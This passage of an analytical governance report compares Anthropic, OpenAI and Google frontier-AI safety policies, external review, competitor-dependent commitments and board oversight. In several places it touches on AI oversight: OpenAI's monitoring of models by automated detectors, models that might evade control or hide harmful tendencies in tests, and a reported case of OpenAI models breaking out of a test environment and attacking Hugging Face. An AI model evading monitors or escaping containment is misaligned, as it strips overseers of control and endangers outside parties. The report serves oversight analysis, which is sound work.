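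The policy requires more if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is lower. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

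Anthropic can redact the public version for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text. All staff with regular clearance received it until July 2026, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions.

### When outsiders must review a report

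Two conditions together make an external review compulsory:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated AI research threshold.
- The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. The company's leadership, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that can appoint a majority of the directors, can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

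Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition applies, though that review may be private. The conditions are still narrow, but Williams and Freund criticized them before the trust had this power.

The three-column table is less clear on this point. In the row on automated AI research, Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as "subject to external review" and does not mention redactions. Read alone, this would require a review of every report once the threshold had been crossed. The column is only a summary, so the narrower rule probably applies, but Anthropic could easily clarify the wording.

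Reviewers who carry out a full review must have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead, and no financial interest in Anthropic. The LTBT must approve them. Anthropic can withhold parts of the report from them only for legal reasons. The reviewers then publish their assessment of the report's reasoning and redactions, and they may criticise the company as long as they don't disclose confidential information. Anthropic does not promise to follow their recommendations.

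Reviews can also arrive late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If Anthropic published the report the day the board received it, the comments could appear 67 days after the coverage date. The company says it will try to complete reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report, but it has not committed to doing so.

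METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took longer. It appeared on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the August report and nearly four months after that report's coverage date. METR examined a private version and extensive unpublished data, but only for that section, whereas a full review must cover the whole report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

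METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. Outsiders can therefore read a well-informed reviewer's judgement but check little of the evidence behind it.

November's announcement makes it harder to tell when review is compulsory. The rule depends on whether a report covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic declared the threshold met largely because of models it expects to have. According to Zinner, Anthropic's newest released model is Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card carries the date 9 November, one day earlier than the announcement. In that card, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The company can therefore have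 met the threshold even if none of its current models counts as highly capable. Its board or the LTBT could settle the matter by asking for a full review of the next report anyway.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Williams and Freund explain that, for future safeguards, Anthropic's previous policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if competitors didn't match it. Version 3.0 starts from a lower level, and Anthropic promises more only if its competitors adopt stronger protections or Anthropic has a clear lead. Appendix A of the policy describes three scenarios.

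| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
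| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay development and release as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard against one of Anthropic's priority risks, and that Anthropic could adopt an equivalent at similar or lower cost or effort | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything |

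Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors will have one within a few months. One competitor has excellent safeguards and the other has poor ones. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first scenario and the careless competitor rules out the second. Anthropic might still have to copy a cheap safeguard from the careful competitor. If the careless competitor then fell far behind, only the careful one would count, and Anthropic would have to match its safeguards or delay.

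The promises to delay therefore don't cover a close race with even one careless competitor. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, because it thinks pausing alone in such a race could do harm. But the public may also need protection most in that situation. Similarly, the promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead ends once a competitor catches up, even if nobody has contained the risk.

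AI companies keep much about their unreleased models and security secret, and Anthropic accepts that it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. It says it will use its best judgement. But as written, a promise to delay takes effect only when the evidence is clear or strong, so uncertainty tends to leave the company free to proceed.

The November announcement makes the question more pressing because the first scenario includes a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If Anthropic is now in that position, its promise depends on how close its competitors are. The policy has no general requirement to publish a finding on whether any scenario applies. A director could ask management for a written finding, with its evidence about each competitor.

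Even when none of the scenarios applies, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The pause of 30 November 2026 looks like an example. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. That condition depends on Anthropic's own safeguards, whereas the promises in Appendix A depend on its competitors. The pause is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its policy requires, but does not oblige it to do so again.

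### How Anthropic has kept its Roadmap

The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a Roadmap of goals, report whether it meets them and set new ones when it does. The company also says it will strive to avoid making a goal easier simply because it can't achieve it. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed, changed and retired goals, keeps each goal's original wording, so outsiders can compare that with how the company graded the result. The table shows the status of the goals on 19 October 2026.

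| Goal | Target date | Result or status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed; update dated 2 April |
| Study how customer data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic later decided not to set a further goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed, in Anthropic's judgement of 8 July |
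| Plan and cost an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Make training and testing more consistent with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly unmet |
| Outperform outside testers at getting around its filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
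| Automate the investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; expanded in October |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | New |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | New |

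The filter-testing goal is the most convincing success, because Anthropic decided in advance how to measure it. The company compared its automated system with outsiders to whom it had offered rewards for getting past its biological weapons filters. Both attempted the same eight questions against three generations of filters, making 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic ran and graded the comparison itself, but gave enough detail for others to question it.

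The result for the secure research environment is harder to judge. The original plan included physical security to match the digital protections, but Anthropic said in October that it had prioritised other work over this. It built working prototypes, listed the controls it would need, and has begun using them. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. A director could reasonably accept "broadly achieved" and still ask about the missing physical controls.

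The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, and to test thoroughly whether its methods could detect a misaligned model. It ran the data check but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its detection methods, though "not as extensively" as it had intended. When it set the goal in February, Anthropic was highly confident in the parts that did not depend on examining the model's internal workings.

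Anthropic said it was retiring the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. That may be a good reason, and the company disclosed the shortfall. But the policy describes the Roadmap as containing concrete plans for alignment, security, safeguards and policy, and in October the Roadmap had no dated alignment goal. The remaining plan was to publish an updated constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Until July, the 90 days started when Anthropic changed the constitution internally, so the company may now have longer to publish a change.

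Anthropic has not labelled any goal as missed, so readers have to find shortfalls by comparing the original wording with the updates, as with the physical security controls. The next Risk Report should make this easier, because it must discuss any goals Anthropic failed to meet. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. A board could check such a commitment while the work was under way, without waiting for Anthropic to grade the result.

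## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers commit to?

OpenAI and Google each promise a particular response when a model reaches one of their thresholds. OpenAI makes the stricter promise, which is to halt development at its highest threshold until it has worked out what safeguards it needs. Google requires a written safety argument before release but does not mention halting development. Both companies can loosen their own requirements when a competitor is less careful.

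### OpenAI's duties at High and Critical

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. When a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently". Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

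OpenAI can show that it has dealt with malicious users by arguing that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A model for vetted customers could therefore refuse less than the public version and still meet the standard. A director should ask which argument a release depends on, because each can fail in a different way, such as when someone finds a way around the refusals or the company vets a customer badly.

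OpenAI's duties at the High level vary by area. For both biology and cybersecurity, it requires tight security and protection against misuse. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misaligned models before large-scale internal use, partly because a model that is skilled at hacking might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control other risks.

The only specific requirement at the High level for AI self-improvement is security. OpenAI released its first public model at that level, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached it. OpenAI had also increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he did not expect these to be enough "if it mattered most".

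At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. In all three areas, it says it will "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve it.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It rated Astra Critical in September 2026 without having made that update, and still linked to its April 2025 explanation of the framework. OpenAI had not promised the update, but its directors should still be able to say which document contains the Critical standard and who approved it.

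### The rewrite OpenAI announced

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still uses the three areas and the High and Critical ratings from version 2. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to produce a new version.

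OpenAI has put its newer rules in separate announcements. Its August rules require monitoring whenever it tests a model or trains one by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. This requirement applies to models that can use tools and are at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, OpenAI requires monitoring of all use with tools.

Automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

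These rules cover more of training than version 2 does, which focuses on release until a model is near the Critical threshold. But OpenAI did not include a procedure for changing them, whereas changes to the framework must go through the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI called that an aspiration. It was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release. A reader who wants OpenAI's current position therefore needs version 2 and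 the later announcements.

### OpenAI's separate framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

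| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |
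| Response to excessive risk | No release; at Critical, a halt to development until a standard exists | No release until further safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Weaker safeguards at a rival | May justify lower requirements | No such provision |
| Publishing changes | No deadline | Within 30 days of a material update |

The two documents share much of their wording. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 in the newer document closely match High and Critical in the older one. But the newer document does not repeat the older one's promise to halt development at this highest level, so a lawyer who reads only the newer document would miss the commitment that could be most burdensome for OpenAI.

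The broader list of risks is also less demanding than it looks. OpenAI has no measurable tiers for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. The document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model could get around human oversight.

### Google's Tracked and Critical levels

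Google's current framework is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. At Tracked and Critical levels, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk before release. At a Critical level, it must also write a safety case showing how it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body has to accept the assessment before Google releases the model to outside users.

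If a Gemini model reached the Critical level for biological weapons, Google might train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and verify some users, then have testers try to get past those protections. In its safety case, Google could argue that attackers would probably fail, that the release was small, or that few people had tried to misuse similar models. The governance body would decide whether this was enough. Google could revise the safety case if later incidents undermined it. Google doesn't promise to publish the safety case, so outsiders may know that it exists but be unable to judge it.

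Google can skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Its governance body must first judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

Google's rules for internal use depend on the risk. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires these safeguards only before external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against employees who might misuse a model. For automated AI research and for models that might evade human control, it also assesses high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating research.

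At the Tracked level for models that might evade control, Google repeats its risk assessment periodically. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That judgement relies heavily on tests of behaviour, and a model able to evade oversight might also be able to hide harmful tendencies in those tests.

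Google does not explicitly commit to halting development. It may keep developing a model that has reached a threshold if it considers the model's weights adequately secure. The other safeguards become mandatory only when it deploys the model.

### Security that depends on the whole industry

Google recommends a level of security for each Critical threshold, based on RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

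| Security level | Critical thresholds | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2+ | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing, such as checks on staff and simulated attacks |
| 3 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | May include controls that stop one person from getting access alone |
| 4 | AI can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities | May include isolating the weights and strengthening data-centre security |

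These are recommendations to the whole industry. Google believes they "will only be effective" if every frontier developer follows them, and repeats this for Level 4. It reasons that the public is hardly any safer if one company protects its weights at great expense but thieves can take an equally capable model from a competitor. Strict security also slows research. For models that could help with cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-funded states might want to steal them, but still recommends only Level 2+, because defenders could also use AI and society could adapt.

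This reasoning works best when several companies have similar models. If Google were the first to fully automate its research teams, no thief could get the same ability elsewhere, so Google's own security would matter a great deal whatever its competitors did.

Google can also accept less security than it recommends. It may decide that its security is adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every company compared itself with the others, none would have to be the first to improve. A director should ask what level of security Google has reached, as well as what it recommends.

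### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI's best-known exception applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

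For example, a competitor might publish the weights of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Anyone could then download the model and remove its protections, so strict vetting of OpenAI's customers would prevent less harm. OpenAI could then argue for loosening that vetting.

The exception requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the competitor's, but that minimum could be very low, since almost any safeguard is stronger than none. The requirement not to increase overall risk therefore matters more, and OpenAI itself assesses whether it meets that requirement. The exception also covers Critical models, so it could in principle weaken OpenAI's strictest requirements.

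Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to announce that a competitor influenced an ordinary decision of this kind, so the absence of a public notice doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored its competitors.

Google includes a similar comparison in its routine assessment of misuse. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It doesn't promise to disclose this. Google doesn't list competitors' models among the factors that can make its deployment safeguards acceptable for automated AI research and loss of control, but it may still compare security.

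| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | At Critical, until it has specified suitable safeguards | No explicit promise to halt |
| Internal use | Reports on models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Protection against misalignment for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity; safeguards during all development at Critical | Safeguards for high-risk uses, but only for AI research and loss of control |
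| Competitors | Promises more if they are safer or clearly behind | May require less if one is less careful | May accept more risk of misuse if similar models have weaker safeguards |
| External review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | At OpenAI's discretion | At Google's discretion |

Competitors' actions can therefore raise Anthropic's requirements but lower OpenAI's. But in a close race with one careless competitor, both companies may go ahead with fewer safeguards than they want the industry to have. OpenAI's public notice is an advantage here, because outsiders would learn from it that competition had changed a requirement.

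### Outside testing before release

OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Google may involve outside experts where appropriate. Neither company promises an independent review of every dangerous model.

Optional testing can still change a release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get around the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused to help.

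After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with all their public safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in an inner layer of protection, which would matter if the filters failed. A board should ask how much time testers had, whether they could switch off safeguards, and what changed because of their findings.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

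The commitments that the other large American developers made in 2025 varied widely in strength. These companies may have revised their policies since, so a board should get the latest version before relying on one.

In its first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk, and to limit access to a small number of experts. If the model would help significantly but not enable the whole scenario, Meta would keep it within a core research team and not release it. The word "uniquely" may exempt a model that can only do what a competitor's model already can.

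Microsoft's policy is called the Frontier Governance Framework, the same name as OpenAI's document for regulators. In the February 2025 version, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. It also considered how much its model added to what existing tools, including models with published weights, could already do. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, Amazon promised only that it would not deploy a model above the framework's thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

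xAI used numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check figures like these more easily than a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards". But a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the second target, so a precise standard can still be a weak one.

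### Chinese developers

METR's list of published policies includes none from mainland China, but seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. These cover practices such as testing and data security and do not include capability thresholds that would require a company to stop.

The closest Chinese equivalent comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops its own models. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. They proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and suspending development or deployment when a model crosses a red line. The framework does not bind commercial developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

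This gap also affects the American policies. One capable model with poor safeguards, from a developer in any country, could be enough for OpenAI to consider its exception or for Google to accept more risk of misuse. Directors at either company can ask which foreign models management already includes when it compares itself with other developers, and how it checked those models' safeguards.

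## Who inside the company decides, and what can its directors refuse?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Directors at both companies can intervene, but releases don't routinely require their approval. To stop a release, directors usually have to learn of it in time and act on their own initiative.

### A release decision at Anthropic

When Anthropic prepares a Risk Report covering a new model, its specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

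Anthropic informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) after its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. It promises to send them the decision, the report and the internal comments "promptly", but sets no deadline. It does not promise to send the comments from outside reviewers, so a director who wants those would need to ask.

Anthropic makes many decisions between Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model, but the policy does not routinely require the board to approve a training run or a release. Anthropic could therefore train, test and release a model before its directors received the next report.

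The Responsible Scaling Officer also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out and settles questions about what it means. This gives one employee a lot of authority, and the policy has no rule on who can appoint or dismiss the officer. Directors could make the officer more independent of the chief executive by requiring the board's consent to a dismissal.

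Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's share prospectus for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer on this point, but it is voluntary. The board also keeps its general authority to overrule management.

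### Where the board has a vote

Anthropic makes an exception for arguments based on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose it concludes that a model could significantly help attackers, but wants to release it because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. If this comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. Giving each of them a veto here is sensible, because a company in a close race can almost always point to a competitor.

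However, the policy has no test for what counts as "major". Since the RSO decides how to interpret the policy, the officer who approves the report would normally also decide whether it needs the board's approval. A director could ask management to restate the case for release without any comparison to competitors. If the case then fails, the comparison played a major role.

The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, and the board consults the LTBT before approving or rejecting them. Directors can therefore refuse to loosen a threshold or drop a commitment, which may be easier than stopping a release because it doesn't delay a product. The table compares the board's and the LTBT's rights under the policy.

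| Matter | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Must approve | Gives its views |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Gives its views | Must approve |
| Extra outside review of a Risk Report | No separate right | Can require one |
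| Briefings on training, tests and safeguards | No regular briefings promised | Regular briefings |
| Staff reports of possible breaches | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No stated right |

The trustees may therefore hear about a planned training run before the directors do. Directors who want the same briefings can ask for them.

### How staff concerns reach the board

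Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the RSO and someone in senior management outside the RSO's reporting line. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses that could keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

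The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones. It hears sooner only when the company has confirmed a report and found a material safety risk. Suppose an employee reports a week before a release that colleagues skipped a required test. If the investigation takes a month, or management decides the lapse was immaterial, the directors may not hear of it until long after the release.

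The policy also has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports alongside the RSO. A board could close both gaps by having one director receive every complaint as it arrives.

An outside firm checks Anthropic's procedures each year. It could test whether the system works by comparing the date of each complaint with the date the board heard about it. Anthropic does not promise to publish the firm's findings, so directors should ask to see them in full.

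### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares with very different powers.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which includes electing the directors the trust does not choose |
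| T | The LTBT | Elects and can generally remove a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They vote by majority, so any four of them control its 50.1%, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

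Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, even if all the public shareholders vote the same way. They can decide a question only if the founders fail to reach a majority among themselves, because the founders' votes are then cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes were for a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would be cast for it too, and it would pass.

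Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their share. Neither these gifts nor new share issues would reduce the founders' 50.1% of the votes, so their financial interest could shrink while their control stayed the same. A pension fund that disagrees with them can try to persuade them or sell its shares, but it can't outvote them.

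The trust elects four of the seven directors. As of October, it had filled three of those seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

The vacant seat weakened the trust's position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company's charter in early October allowed the chief executive to break a tied vote. If the trust's three directors had voted against a release and the other three for it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided. A director should check whether the charter Anthropic adopted for the share offering also contains this rule.

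The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, also reports that Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement for an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most board seats. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

### How the trust can lose its majority

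The nominating committee can challenge the trust over one of the four seats, held by a director the trust must name as "designated". When the trust chooses someone for that seat, or tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse and let employees vote on the decision. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. It is consistent with the cover of the prospectus, where Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

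One director can give management a majority, even when the trust chose most of the board. The founders' share elects three of the seven directors. Suppose the trust tries to remove the designated director for siding with management, but the committee refuses and the employees vote to keep that director. Management then has four of the seven votes.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. According to loops, the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust before the share offering, though the trust's unpublished agreement might have given them one.

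It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many own shares that could lose value if the company held back a product, but employees may understand the risks better than most directors.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. In October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees.

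Accounts differ on what the trust can do besides choosing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that predates the prospectus, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

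Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. This is an important power, but it covers only those reports. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That notice would give them time to warn directors they can usually replace.

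### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

After OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can order changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker traces these powers to a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025.

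OpenAI's committee has a clearer right to refuse than Anthropic's policy gives its directors. It can refuse without showing that management broke a rule or waiting for an argument about marginal risk. But outsiders can't easily tell how willing the committee is to use this power, because companies aren't required to publish much about how their boards work.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint or remove all of its directors. Many people sit on both boards, which led Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, to worry that the prospect of profit could affect the foundation's directors. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board but can't vote there.

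The committee has a weaker role in changing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators. OpenAI's legal department manages the changes and presents material ones to the committee "for oversight", with no stated requirement that the committee approve them. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary sees the changes on the same terms. That subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its directors oversee the models' risks there. They should ask whether they could keep a model out of Europe after Altman had approved it.

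### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Directors also depend on the staff who produce the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public.

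OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team had the whole picture any more, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it. A director could ask who combines the separate assessments before they reach the Safety Advisory Group, and whether that person can object to a release. In May, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it, so the board should also know who has that job now.

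### Google's councils and Alphabet's board

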